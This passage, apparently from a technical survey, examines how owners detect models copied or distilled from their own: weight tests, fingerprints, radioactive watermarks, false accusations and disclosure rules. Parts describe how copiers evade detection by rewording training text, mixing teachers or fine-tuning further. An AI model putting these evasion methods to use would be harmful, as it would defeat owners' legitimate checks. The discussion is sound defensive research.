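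The p-value is a rank, as in Zhu and colleagues' permutation test, so with 50 independent shadows it can't fall below 1/51, or about 2%. A p-value of 0.001 would require about a thousand shadows, which few owners of a large model could afford. Chen and Du also trained the suspects by the same procedure as the shadows, which a real investigator would have to guess. The independent models learned from reference answers rather than from another model's reasoning, so the trial doesn't show whether the test would clear a student of a different teacher, which is probably the most common innocent explanation.

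| Method | What the tester needs | Students detected | Wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues | Token probabilities from the suspect and an earlier version; answers from candidate teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19, but 5 of 19 with an unfamiliar teacher |
| SCOUT (Jang and colleagues) | Answers from the suspect and candidate teachers | 18 of 19 (maths), 15 of 19 (conversation) | 0 of 19 in both |
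| Chen and Du | Logged training questions; the teacher's reasoning; the suspect's next-token predictions; 100 shadow models | All | None; estimated rate about 2% |

Chen and Du's test, in the last row, is narrower than the others because it covers only one teacher and one suspect, as a lawsuit would. Someone must first show that the logged questions were used to train the suspect. SCOUT and the reference-based method instead pick from a list of possible teachers, and they give wrong results if the list is badly chosen.

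### How a student inherits a watermark

All three methods rely on habits that the teacher happens to have. An owner can also give the teacher a habit on purpose by watermarking its text, then check whether a student picks it up. Google already uses a text watermark called SynthID in its Gemini models, and Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026, as Chang and colleagues report.

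The domain-specific watermark described earlier makes a model choose "green" tokens slightly more often. Many newer watermarks leave the model's probabilities alone and replace the dice. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, build on one called Gumbel-max. A secret key and the last few tokens together determine a number R between 0 and 1 for every possible next token. The numbers look random to anyone without the key. If the model gives a token the probability p, the software picks the token with the largest value of

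R^(1/p)

Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and R is 0.9 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Their values are 0.81 and 0.16, so the first token is chosen. If the model had instead given the first token a probability of 10% and the second 90%, the values would be 0.35 and 0.36, and the second would be chosen despite its lower R. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it.

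With a fixed key, though, the watermark always favours the same continuation after the same few words. A student trained on thousands of the teacher's answers learns to give those continuations slightly higher probabilities. Its own text, generated by ordinary random sampling without the key, then contains slightly more tokens with a high R than chance would produce. Researchers call such a watermark "radioactive".

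The TextSeal watermark alternates at random between two keys, so that the same question doesn't always get the same answer. To test whether the watermark passes to a student model, Sander and colleagues had a watermarked 14-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solve mathematics problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 2,352 of the solutions. The student's score on school mathematics rose from 64.5% to 79.9%, and the test for the watermark gave a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰.

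That test is demanding to run because the tester needs both the training text and access to the student's predictions on it. The tester feeds the teacher's original solutions into the student and records which token the student would choose at each point. The experiment covered only a handful of students, too few to estimate how often the test would miss a copy. The researchers checked for false positives on a million Wikipedia passages and found no more than expected, but that check only tested whether text carries the watermark, so it doesn't show how often the test would wrongly flag a model that wasn't distilled from the teacher.

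### Finding the watermark in the student's own writing

A tester who can only use the suspect model as a customer needs a watermark strong enough to detect in the model's ordinary answers. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) puts one into mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The owner trains three secret experts to prefer a secret quarter of the vocabulary. Because this preference is in the weights, someone who steals the model can't switch it off by changing how the software picks tokens.

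To test a text, the owner runs it through the watermarked model to find the places where the secret experts would have acted, and counts the green tokens that follow. The score, Z, works like the one for the domain-specific watermark, except that the expected share, μ, is the probability that the original, unwatermarked model gives to green tokens at each of those places. If a 300-token text has 110 such places and μ is always 25%, 27.5 green tokens are expected, and finding 45 would give a Z of 3.9.

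The researchers tried this on eight models. On average, the test detected 92.5% of watermarked texts of 300 tokens, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of unwatermarked ones, and the watermark lowered the models' accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. For distillation, they used two of the eight, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, as teachers. Each teacher continued 40,000 opening passages, writing up to 512 tokens for each, and Llama 3 8B, which has no experts, was trained on the resulting texts. The test flagged 79.2% of the texts by OLMoE's student and 81.1% of those by DeepSeek's. It flagged 1.4% and 1.3% of the texts by control students, whose teachers had no watermark.

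These are rates for single texts, so testing several texts can give much stronger evidence that a model was distilled. If the texts were independent, a control student would have three or more of ten texts flagged about once in 3,000 trials, while a distilled student would typically have eight flagged. But each teacher and setting had only one distilled student, and the texts may not be independent, because a model that happened to use the secret words often without being distilled would do so in every text. Te Lintelo and colleagues recommend including control students when setting the threshold.

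Chang and colleagues ran by far the largest trial, with 1,200 students for each version of the watermark. They distilled the same 14-billion-weight teacher, with TextSeal, into 24 different models of between 135 million and 8.2 billion weights. Their test, WM-Basin, reads only the suspect's answers, about a million tokens of them, and works in four steps:

1. A small model that has never seen the watermark serves as a probe. For the suspect's answers, the tester calculates the gradient, here the direction in which the probe's weights would have to change to make those answers more likely.
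2. The tester does the same for answers that the teacher writes under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that nobody has used.
3. Most of each gradient reflects the subject and the general style, so the tester removes the 100 main directions in which unwatermarked models differ.
4. What remains of the suspect's gradient is compared with what remains for each of the 1,000 keys. The p-value is the real key's rank divided by 1,000.

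The decoy keys serve the same purpose as the shuffled neurons in the permutation test. The false-positive rate is exact because the owner drew the real key at random, whereas none of this section's methods without a watermark has an exact rate. As a check, the researchers trained 50 students on unwatermarked answers, and the test flagged none of them. Preparing the test takes a lot of work, because the teacher has to answer 512 questions under each of the 1,000 keys, but the owner can reuse the answers for any number of suspects.

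How many students the test caught depended on how many preceding tokens the watermark used to choose its favourites:

| Preceding tokens | WM-Basin, 1% false positives | WM-Basin, 0.1% | Older test that counts favoured tokens, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 78% | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 65% | 45% | 1% |

A longer window makes each context rarer, so the student sees it less often and learns less from it. Chang and colleagues say the test mostly missed students that had failed to learn mathematics, and conclude that evading it means giving up the skill the copier wanted. Their figures support the claim about missed students better than the conclusion. Students built on Qwen3-8B-Base got 87% of school mathematics problems right, yet with the three-token window the test caught only 24% of these students at the strictest setting.

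### Rewritten answers

A copier who suspects a watermark, or just wants to hide the teacher's style, can have the teacher's answers reworded before training on them. Chen and Du found that the evidence of copying weakened when the teacher reworded its own reasoning, and weakened further when a Mistral model reworded it. The test still flagged every such student at a 5% false-positive rate, but their totals fell in the gap between the two groups. Training new shadow models on reworded text restored a clear result, but this helps only if the owner guesses that the answers were reworded.

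With the one-token watermark, WM-Basin still caught all 15 students whose training text had been mildly reworded. But Chang and colleagues conclude from their trials that rewriting can hide the watermark in a student's output, while leaving evidence that a tester with access to the weights could find. Nobody has published a trial of reworded training text for the mixture-of-experts watermark. Rewording the stolen model's output cut detection to 35% for OLMoE and 57% for DeepSeek, which suggests that rewording the training text would lower detection too.

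Even an unusual instruction to the teacher can disguise its style. When Rawat and colleagues had Llama 3.3 answer in a special format, their method identified it as the teacher of only two of four students. Showing the candidate teachers a few of the student's answers, so that they copied its format, raised this to three. It is also unclear which model the method would identify if one wrote the answers and another reworded them. It might well be the second, which would put the blame on the wrong company.

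### Several teachers

Developers often train on answers from more than one model. Rawat and colleagues designed their test for students of a single teacher, and SCOUT also names only one. Both tests name a teacher only when the leading candidate is well ahead of the runner-up. If a student had learned equally from two teachers, it might strongly resemble both without either test naming one, because neither teacher would be far ahead of the other.

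The traces themselves can survive when a model learns from more than one teacher. Dream-7B, which writes by gradually filling in a whole passage rather than word by word, learned from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jang and colleagues found that its grammar moved towards both teachers, and that four later versions kept the resemblance. They already knew which models were the teachers, so their finding describes the traces but does not count as a successful detection.

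A watermark avoids the runner-up problem because each owner looks only for its own key, but mixing training text from different sources dilutes the watermark. With the three-token window and a 1% false-positive rate, WM-Basin did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text was watermarked, and it detected over 90% of students once the share reached 75%. A copier who took a tenth of the training text from each of ten providers might therefore escape detection by all of them.

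### Training after distillation

How much evidence of copying survives later training depends on the type of training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers, leaves most of the evidence in place. WM-Basin still detected 93–100% of students after reinforcement learning, even with the three-token window. Of the 12 descendants that SCOUT traced to DeepSeek-R1, ten had been through similar training with no further answers from the teacher, and the other two had received more of the teacher's answers.

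Unlike reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on somebody else's text made the students hard to detect. When Chang and colleagues gave their students a further 1,900 examples of reasoning about programming and science, detection fell to 1%, the rate expected by chance. After 1,206 examples of mathematics in eight languages, it fell to 4%. This makes sense because reinforcement learning works on text that the student writes in its inherited style, while new examples teach a new style. Fine-tuning also moved the weights at least ten times as far as reinforcement learning did.

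The copier loses little performance by doing this. After the programming and science examples, the students' scores rose by 2.4 points on one mathematics benchmark and fell by 2.6 on another. Chang and colleagues argue that the watermark survives in the weights, because a white-box test still detected 95% of these students. But that test runs the students on the text they were distilled on. Chang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the result shows the students still have that text memorized, not that the watermark has survived. Jang and colleagues likewise warn that further fine-tuning can make an earlier teacher impossible to recover.

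### Questions outside the copied subject

A student that learned only mathematics from a teacher may show no trace of it elsewhere. Chang and colleagues tested the same 100 students, distilled on one collection of mathematics problems, with questions from five sources. These are the shares that WM-Basin caught at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Questions from | One-token watermark | Three-token watermark |
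|---|---|---|
| The same collection | 100% | 83% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 74% | 38% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14% | 10% |
| Programming | 5% | 4% |
| General chat | 1% | 1% |

The test did not work well even with school mathematics questions, because they were too different from the training questions. Results vary more for the methods without a watermark. Using only programming questions, Rawat and colleagues could identify the teachers of student models trained on mathematics. But when Jang and colleagues asked 12 descendants of DeepSeek's distilled models everyday questions, the reference-based method traced none of them with one set of questions and four with another, while SCOUT traced all 12 with both sets.

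Before choosing the questions, an owner therefore has to decide what the copier was trying to copy, and the logs may be the only evidence of that. If the owner guesses wrong, the test will probably find nothing, and the suspect's operator can't fairly present that result as proof of innocence.

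## False accusations

On 1 January 2026, the chief executive of Sionic AI, a South Korean company, claimed on LinkedIn that its rival Upstage had derived its new language model from a Chinese one. Upstage was competing in a government project that required models trained from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some normalisation scales in Upstage's Solar Open 100B and those in Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage presented its training records in a livestreamed session on 2 January, and the chief executive of Sionic AI apologised on 3 January.

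Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains the mistake. The first analysis measured the cosine of the angle between two lists of scales. Most of these scales are positive and of similar size, so almost any two lists point in nearly the same direction. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine of 0.99, even though one rises and the other falls. Subtracting each list's average first turns the cosine into a correlation, which is −1 for these two lists.

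At their most similar layer, Solar and GLM had a cosine of 0.99 but a correlation of only 0.02. Phi-3.5-MoE, an independent Microsoft model, had almost the same cosine and correlation with each of them. INTELLECT-3, which was fine-tuned from GLM, had a correlation with it of about 1. If the accuser had first compared a single unrelated model, they would have seen that a cosine of 0.99 was not evidence of copying.

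The corrected figure doesn't prove that Upstage was innocent, though. The scales are less than 0.0002% of the model's weights, and a copier can change them without changing the model's answers. Upstage's training logs and checkpoints were better evidence. Digital Today reports that Upstage showed them to about 70 people from industry and government.

### How many flagged models are copies

Suppose a website tests 10,000 models, of which 20 are copies. The test catches 90% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of independent models, so it flags 18 copies and about 100 of the 9,980 independent models. Only 18 of the roughly 118 flagged models, or about 15%, are copies, even though the test is right about 99% of independent models.

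Changing the test changes that share a great deal. The error rates below are invented, but the pattern is general:

| Test | Copies flagged | Independent models flagged | Share of flagged models that are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Looser: catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 19 | 499 | 4% |
| Stricter: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 14 | 10 | 58% |
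| Two unrelated tests like the original, both required | 16 | 1 | 94% |

The looser test catches one more copy but leads to false accusations against about 400 more developers. The second test helps most, but only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If the same innocent resemblance triggers both tests, the second might also flag half of the 100 independent models, and only about a quarter of the models flagged by both would be copies.

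The evidence that existed before the test matters just as much:

odds of copying after the test = odds before × (share of copies caught ÷ share of independent models flagged)

A positive result on the original test multiplies the odds of copying by 90. For a model picked at random from the website, this raises the probability of copying from 0.2% to about 15%. If request logs had already put the probability at 50%, the same result would raise it to 99%. A positive result from a mass screening is therefore a reason to investigate, while the same result for a model already under suspicion can be strong evidence of copying.

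False positives accumulate when a tester compares one suspect with many possible parents, just as they do when an owner repeats a test. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by ranking the candidate parents and a set of control models by their similarity to the suspect. If a control ranks first, the procedure stops and names no parent. Otherwise, it tests the leading candidate against all the others, correcting for the number of comparisons.

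Lowering a test's threshold to catch copies that are hard to recognise can lead to false accusations. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* gives ZeroPrint scores for five versions of Mistral 7B fine-tuned for particular languages or fields. The hardest to recognise, a coding model, scored 0.17. Four of the five independent models scored higher, including Llama 3 8B at 0.30. A threshold low enough to catch the coding model would also flag those four, and one high enough to clear all the independent models would miss two of the five copies. The paper's own method did separate the two groups, but narrowly, with the lowest copy scoring 0.25 and the highest independent model 0.20.

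### When the accuser is dishonest

An accusation can also be deliberately false. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied an accuser who claims ownership of somebody else's independent model. In the schemes they examined, the accuser gives a judge a set of inputs and expected answers, and the judge checks how often the suspect model gives those answers. The accuser is supposed to pick inputs for which only copies should give the expected answers, but a dishonest accuser can pick altered images that fool most models trained for the same task, so that independent models also match.

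The attack requires data similar to what the suspect's makers used, and a few helper models trained on it. Preparing the false evidence took 9 to 19 minutes on one graphics processor, plus the time to train two to ten helper models. The accuser's own model can be much worse than the one they claim. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model had 75% accuracy could claim one with 86%.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 watermarking and fingerprinting schemes, including IPGuard, and argue that all share this weakness. For each of the six they tested, they calculated a strict threshold, based on the scores of known copies, and a middle one that also took independent models into account. The table gives the scores of *independent* models under attack, with the middle and strict thresholds in brackets. The CIFAR-10 models had different architectures and training data from the accuser's. The last column is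 for Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-analysis service.

| Scheme | Supposed evidence of copying | CIFAR-10 | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | Memorised wrong labels on unrelated images | 94% (29%, 48%) | 68% (42%, 59%) |
| EWE | Memorised labels tied to ordinary features | 69% (33%, 64%) | 68% (3%, 2%) |
| Li | Memorised labels on ordinary-looking images | 94% (62%, 100%) | 68% (56%, 56%) |
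| DAWN | Wrong answers planted in a service's replies | 69% (39%, 76%) | 68% (26%, 45%) |
| Lukas | Shared mistakes on adversarial examples | 94% (58%, 87%) | 68% (29%, 36%) |
| Dataset inference | Signs of training on the owner's data | 100% (81%, 73%) | 100% (14%, 8%) |

Every false claim passed the middle threshold. Liu and colleagues report that only Li's scheme resisted false claims at the strict threshold, but by their own figures DAWN also did so on CIFAR-10 in this setting. The strict threshold can also miss stolen copies, since a copy that the thief has changed slightly can fall below it. The Amazon result is less dramatic than it looks because the task had only two possible labels, so random guessing would match half the time, and some of the thresholds were far below that.

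### Why a timestamp is not enough

One safeguard is to make owners register their evidence in advance. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment (a short code that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them), and a trusted service records the date. This stops an accuser from constructing evidence to fit a finished model. The date also shows who registered first when two parties claim the same model.

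But Liu and colleagues' attack works under this rule, because the dishonest accuser doesn't need to have seen the suspect model. Images that fool most models today will probably fool many of next year's, so the accuser can register them and wait. The registration date is genuine, but the images are still worthless as evidence of copying. Without timestamps, a false claim is even easier to make, because the accuser can tailor the inputs to a particular model.

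A judge can also run the accuser's test on independent models that the accuser has never seen. If the test identifies those models as copies too, the accusation fails. This check needs the timestamp, because an accuser could otherwise tailor inputs to the suspect that would not make the test flag the judge's models. The check also costs money, and an accuser who brings many disputes might learn enough about the judge's models to evade it. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them.

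The judge can instead generate the test cases, as in the *iSeal* scheme. For fingerprints that the owner finds in a finished model, the judge can wait until a dispute arises, but for a watermark, the judge must be involved before the owner releases the model.

A developer worried about false claims could also use adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this cut the false match rate from 94% to 33%, but training took 3 to 30 times as long and accuracy fell by about three percentage points. The 33% rate is still above the middle threshold for Adi's scheme.

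White-box tests can also support false accusations if they depend on inputs that the accuser chooses. Zhang and colleagues, who developed SELF, found inputs that made Qwen1.5-7B look closely related to Llama 2 7B under HuREF, without changing either model. This manipulation is not possible with a test that reads only the weights, because it uses no inputs.

### Targeted fingerprints

DeepJudge and similar tests compare how two models behave on a set of inputs, without requiring any particular answer. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, attacked three tests of this kind by reversing the earlier trick. Their dishonest accuser uses images that are so easy that every competent model gives the same confident answer, which makes independent models seem close to the accuser's. These are the average distances from the accuser's model, where lower means more alike:

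| Test | Images | Independent models before | Independent models after | Real copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff | Dogs | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| ModelDiff | Flowers | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| Zest | Dogs | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| Zest | Flowers | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.072 |
| SAC | Dogs | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| SAC | Flowers | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.081 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that all three tests are vulnerable. The figures for ModelDiff clearly support this, because independent models ended up closer to the accuser's model than the average copy was. With Zest, they remained further away than the average copy, so a false claim would succeed only if the threshold for calling a model a copy were generous. The attack barely affected SAC, which was already unreliable. In a separate trial without any attack, SAC wrongly reported copying in 40% of 144 comparisons with independent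 models.

FIT-Print makes the test harder to satisfy by accident. The owner registers a specific pattern of 256 bits, such as a small black-and-white logo, and then adjusts 256 test images until the owner's model reproduces it. In one version, each bit depends on whether the adjustment changes the model's answer a little or a lot. The tester reads the pattern from the suspect model and counts the wrong bits. If an independent model got each bit right by the toss of a coin, it would have about 128 wrong. The chance of t or fewer wrong bits would be

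P = Σ C(256, d) / 2²⁵⁶, summed over d = 0 to t

where C(256, d) is the number of ways to choose which d bits are wrong. With t = 80, this is about one in a billion, so the test accepts up to 80 errors.

FIT-Print identified all 48 copies in the trial, including pruned, extracted and transferred ones, and flagged none of the 144 independent comparisons. It also resisted an accuser who optimised the test images to work on independent models, but Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have only experimental evidence of this resistance, not a proof. The one-in-a-billion figure assumes random test images, which a dishonest accuser wouldn't use.

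The coin-toss assumption can also fail without dishonesty. In one version of FIT-Print, independent models got an average of 37% of the bits wrong, rather than the expected 50%, when the tester could see only the top label. If each bit independently had a 37% chance of being wrong, 80 or fewer errors would occur about 3% of the time. The trial found no false positives, but an owner should measure the bit error rate on control models before quoting the formula.

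FIT-Print requires only modest computation. Preparing the images took less than 36 minutes even for the largest image model tried, though the owner must also make several modified copies of the model to use in the preparation. The bigger obstacle is that FIT-Print needs a trusted body to register models and fingerprints, and none yet exists for this purpose. Shao and colleagues suggest that intellectual property offices or AI regulators could fill this role.

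### Innocent reasons for similarity

Even an honest test, with inputs that nobody has manipulated, can detect a real resemblance that has nothing to do with copying the owner's model. Each innocent explanation needs its own control models:

| Innocent cause | What the models may share | Controls to include |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training data | Skills and mistakes | Models trained separately on the same or similar data |
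| A common ancestor | Weights | The ancestor and other models fine-tuned from it |
| A common teacher | Style and answers | Other students of that teacher |
| A standard architecture | Layout and typical ranges of values | Unrelated models with the same architecture and size |

A test can mistake an independent model for a copy because of the data the model was trained on. Dataset inference looks for signs that a model learned from the owner's data. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found an independent model that scored 90% on this test without any attack, well above the 73% threshold based on real copies. Testing only on models trained on unrelated data would not have revealed this problem.

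Weight tests are particularly prone to false accusations when two models share an ancestor. If two companies separately fine-tune Llama 2, their models will get a tiny p-value in Zhu and colleagues' tests, although neither company took anything from the other. Most of the related pairs in that study were pairs of Llama 2 descendants. To prove that a suspect model came from one particular descendant, its owner has to show that the suspect resembles that descendant more than other descendants do.

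A merged model can have several parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises methods that name only the most similar model as the source. It proposes a procedure that returns a set of likely relatives and limits how often that set includes an unrelated model.

Common teachers are the hardest to control for. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that agreement between models may be inherited, since developers widely reuse text written by other models. Rawat and colleagues suspect that most leading language models have already learned from one another. For their experiments, they mainly chose models from different US companies, whose terms limit such training, but they acknowledge that earlier distillation was harder to rule out for the Qwen models. If a control has learned from the owner's model, it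 will score too high, which will lead the tester to set the threshold too high and miss copies. The tester may also mistake a common teacher's influence for the owner's if none of the controls learned from that teacher.

Architecture is the easiest property to match when choosing a control model, as Phi's role in the Upstage case shows. Good controls should also match the suspect's accuracy and any later training, as earlier sections explain. In practice, no single model will match on everything, so a tester needs several controls and should report each one's score, because an average could hide an independent model that looks exactly like a copy.

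### What a p-value proves

In the example of 10,000 models, 85% of the flagged models would be independent even if every one of them had a p-value below 0.01, so a p-value should not be read as the probability that a suspect is independent.

The p-value is also reliable only if the assumptions about how independent models behave are correct. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain this difficulty for a related test, membership inference, which checks whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The test may, for instance, measure whether the model predicts the text unusually well. Calculating its false-positive rate requires knowing how the same model would have behaved if it had not been trained on that text, and nobody outside the company can retrain a large commercial model to find out.

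Ideally, a copy-detection test would compare the suspect model with a control trained in exactly the same way but without the owner's weights or outputs. The tester has to use other people's models instead, and these substitutes can mislead. Substitutes can also mislead in tests of whether a model was trained on a disputed text. Testers have compared the disputed text with text written after the model's training ended, but newer text mentions different dates and events, so the model may predict it less accurately for that reason alone.

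The solution that Zhang, Das and colleagues prefer is to use randomness under the owner's control. For example, a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article. If a model later ranks the real number among the 1,000 most likely of the billion possibilities, the probability of this happening by chance is at most

1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = one in a million

This holds no matter how the company trained its model, as long as the newspaper drew the number at random and the model didn't learn from that number. The same idea underlies Zhu and colleagues' shuffled neurons and the decoy keys in WM-Basin, the watermark test for distilled models.

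The guarantee no longer holds if someone chooses the "random" number to get a good result. An owner who tried many watermark keys in Chang and colleagues' test and reported only the best would get a small p-value from almost any model. Timestamping the key prevents this, but a dishonest owner might still register a key that fits most models, so it would be safer for the judge to draw the key at random.

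Zhu and colleagues' test gives an exact p-value. A low value shows that two models' weights share an origin, but it doesn't show who copied whom.

A test result used in a dispute must also hold up when the other side challenges it. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) imagine a prosecutor who presents a test result, an accused developer who may have reworded the training text, and a judge who can't see the training data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on five collections of text, then repeated the training with reworded versions. With LoRA fine-tuning, the average AUC of eight membership tests fell from 0.66–0.69 to 0.56–0.60. The models trained on reworded text did at least as well as those trained on the original text when tested on what they had learned.

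Some of the signal survived, especially when training updated every weight. Ertan and colleagues still conclude that membership inference should not serve as evidence in court by itself, because rewording changes the scores so much that no fixed threshold stays reliable. A threshold set on one kind of text can also produce too many false positives on another. Copy-detection tests measure something different, and some are much more accurate, but the same objection applies to any test whose threshold was set on models or text unlike those in the dispute.

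### What the accuser should disclose

The accused needs enough information to repeat the test and look for an innocent explanation. The judge should therefore expect the accuser to provide:

- the exact version of the owner's model, with proof of when it existed;
- the code and random choices used to make the test cases, and the date on which they were fixed;
- the threshold, and whether anyone had seen the suspect's results before setting it;
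- every control model's score, with the reason for including that model;
- the number of suspects, candidate parents and versions of the test that the accuser tried;
- the suspect's unedited answers, or the weights that the tester examined.

The accused should be able to add control models. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) show that the tests they studied often flagged texts or images that merely resembled the training data, so an accused party could discredit an auditor by demonstrating those errors to a court. An accuser who has already tested the most similar innocent models is in a much stronger position.

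An accused developer can also provide evidence that no outside test can, such as training logs, intermediate checkpoints and records of data purchases. These can show how a model developed, as Upstage's records did. They still need checking, because people can forge a training history for less than the cost of the original training, according to work cited by Liu and colleagues. Documents may matter more than any test. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 copyright case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, without technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

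Disclosure can weaken a test, because copiers can train on exposed test cases, as the DeepJudge trials showed. A public register can also leak information. In the FIT-Print trials, an adversary who knew the registered pattern but not the test images raised one version's error rate from 5% to 15%. That was still well below the 32% limit, but worse than the result for an adversary who knew neither.

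A commitment lets the owner prove that the test cases existed without publishing them, but the owner must eventually reveal them to someone for checking. The judge could first secure a fixed copy of the suspect model, or a complete record of its answers if the weights are unavailable, and only then show the cases to the accused. The accused could then examine the evidence but not change it. If the owner fears wider leaks, a neutral expert could check the evidence instead. Even then, the owner should not reuse those test cases.

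## Keeping a test useful as adversaries adapt

An owner who expects more than one dispute needs a routine for renewing the test, and should decide on it before there is a suspect. The steps below are in the order an owner would take them.

### Write down what the adversary knows

The owner should start by writing down their assumptions about the adversary. These should cover whether the adversary has the weights, has read the method or seen earlier test cases, controls the service that answers the questions, and has other good models. They should also cover how much quality the adversary would give up to escape detection. Each assumption rules out some tests. For example, an adversary who has the weights and knows the method can easily evade a test that compares neurons by position.

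Nasery and colleagues state their assumptions in four short points, so a reader can work out which results would change if an assumption were false. Shao and colleagues are vaguer in the ZeroPrint paper, where they assume an adversary who may fine-tune the model or change its system prompt to hide its origin, but don't specify whether the adversary knows how ZeroPrint works.

The safest assumption is that the adversary knows the whole method but none of the test cases. Cryptographers design ciphers the same way, with a public algorithm and a secret key. A secret method is hard to defend in a dispute, because the judge and the accused need to repeat the test. A secret method also loses its value permanently if it leaks, whereas an owner can replace leaked test cases.

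Publishing a test's method can conflict with keeping its test cases secret. modelDNA samples about half a million numbers from each large weight matrix, at positions calculated from a published seed, so that anyone can repeat its verdicts. An adversary can calculate the same positions and change only the weights there, about 3% of the total in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. An owner could run the same code with a secret seed and reveal the seed only to the judge. The owner would then have to sample the tool's 37 reference models again, which would take a little over an hour at about two minutes each.

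### Hold test cases in reserve

The owner should prepare several batches of test cases in advance, each with different seeds and random choices, and register a separate commitment for each batch. Disclosing one batch then reveals nothing about the others. Once anyone outside, such as an operator or an opposing expert, has seen a batch, the owner should record who saw it and when, and retire it.

Smaller batches make the supply of test images last longer. Suppose an owner runs DeepJudge's robustness distance (RobD) on 100 images instead of 1,000. For an independent model that labels 92% of the altered images correctly, chance would typically shift the result by √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100), or 2.7 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 threshold is about ten points below that model's score, so 100 images would usually be enough to keep the score above the threshold. The CIFAR-10 test images would then supply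 100 batches instead of ten.

Preparing test cases early matters most when they are slow to make. DeepJudge makes its black-box cases in seconds, but TRAP, which searches for odd suffixes that make a language model give a chosen answer, is much slower. Running TRAP on four models with two graphics cards took about three hours in *SoK*, a survey of fingerprinting for language models (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025).

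A retired batch can still help expose a copy that was trained to evade it. When an adversary trained a copy on DeepJudge's exposed cases, the copy labelled nearly all of them correctly but still made the mistakes of the owner's model on new ones. An owner can therefore send a retired batch together with a fresh one and check whether the suspect model is much more accurate on the retired batch. An honest operator who retrains on customers' images might produce a gap in accuracy too, but it should be small, because an independent model already labels most of both batches correctly.

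The owner should also decide in advance when to renew the test, for instance after every exposure and once every six months, and should never renew it because a verdict was disappointing. Each additional test of the same suspect adds to the chance of wrongly flagging it. If the owner plans up to five tests and wants to keep that chance to at most 1% overall, each test can have a false-positive rate of only 0.2%.

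### Add evidence that fails for other reasons

If an adversary has found a way to defeat a metric on any test cases, new test cases won't make it effective again. The owner then needs another metric, which will help only if the same evasion doesn't defeat it too.

One of two additions to DeepJudge that Chen and colleagues suggest is the conferrable ensemble method (CEM), which looks for adversarial examples that fool copies but not independent models. They note that adversarial training can defeat CEM. It also defeats RobD, so a copy that escaped one test would probably escape the other, and adding CEM would mostly count the same evidence twice.

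They also suggest dataset inference. Adversarial training might not remove signs of the owner's data, so this metric could catch copies that RobD misses. But it can also flag independent models trained on similar data, so the owner shouldn't rely on it alone.

A better metric isn't always a different kind of evidence. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, improved on ZeroPrint's approach. SetPrint takes four programming questions and makes four altered versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. It collects ten answers to every version, turns them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates how each alteration changed the average answer. The score is

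score = average similarity of the two models' changes for the same alteration − average similarity over all pairs of changes

The subtraction removes what the models have in common regardless of the alteration. At a 1% false-positive rate, it raised the share of copies caught from 33% to 40%. In the same trial, ZeroPrint caught 32%.

SetPrint and ZeroPrint have partly different weaknesses. A spell-checker that corrects questions before they reach the model would undo SetPrint's alterations but not ZeroPrint's, which replace words with near-synonyms. However, an operator who sends suspicious questions to another model would defeat both tests. An owner who already uses ZeroPrint would therefore gain more from adding a watermark, or any test that examines the model's weights, than from adding SetPrint.

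### Treat disagreement as a finding

modelDNA combines four signals from the weights: how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, the normalisation scales and biases, the cosine between sampled weights, and the singular values of some matrices. A logistic formula turns the four similarities, s₁ to s₄, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄))

Bin Adil and Aamir don't allow any of the weights w₁ to w₄ to be negative, because a negative weight might let an adversary lower the probability by making a signal look *more* similar. A probability of at least 0.90 counts as a match, and one between 0.50 and 0.90 as suggestive but not conclusive.

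They tried the tool on 13 public models with documented parents and on 107 unrelated pairs. It matched all 13 models to the right parent and none of the unrelated pairs. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94 and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66. (They describe the middle band as empty, but 0.66 falls within it.)

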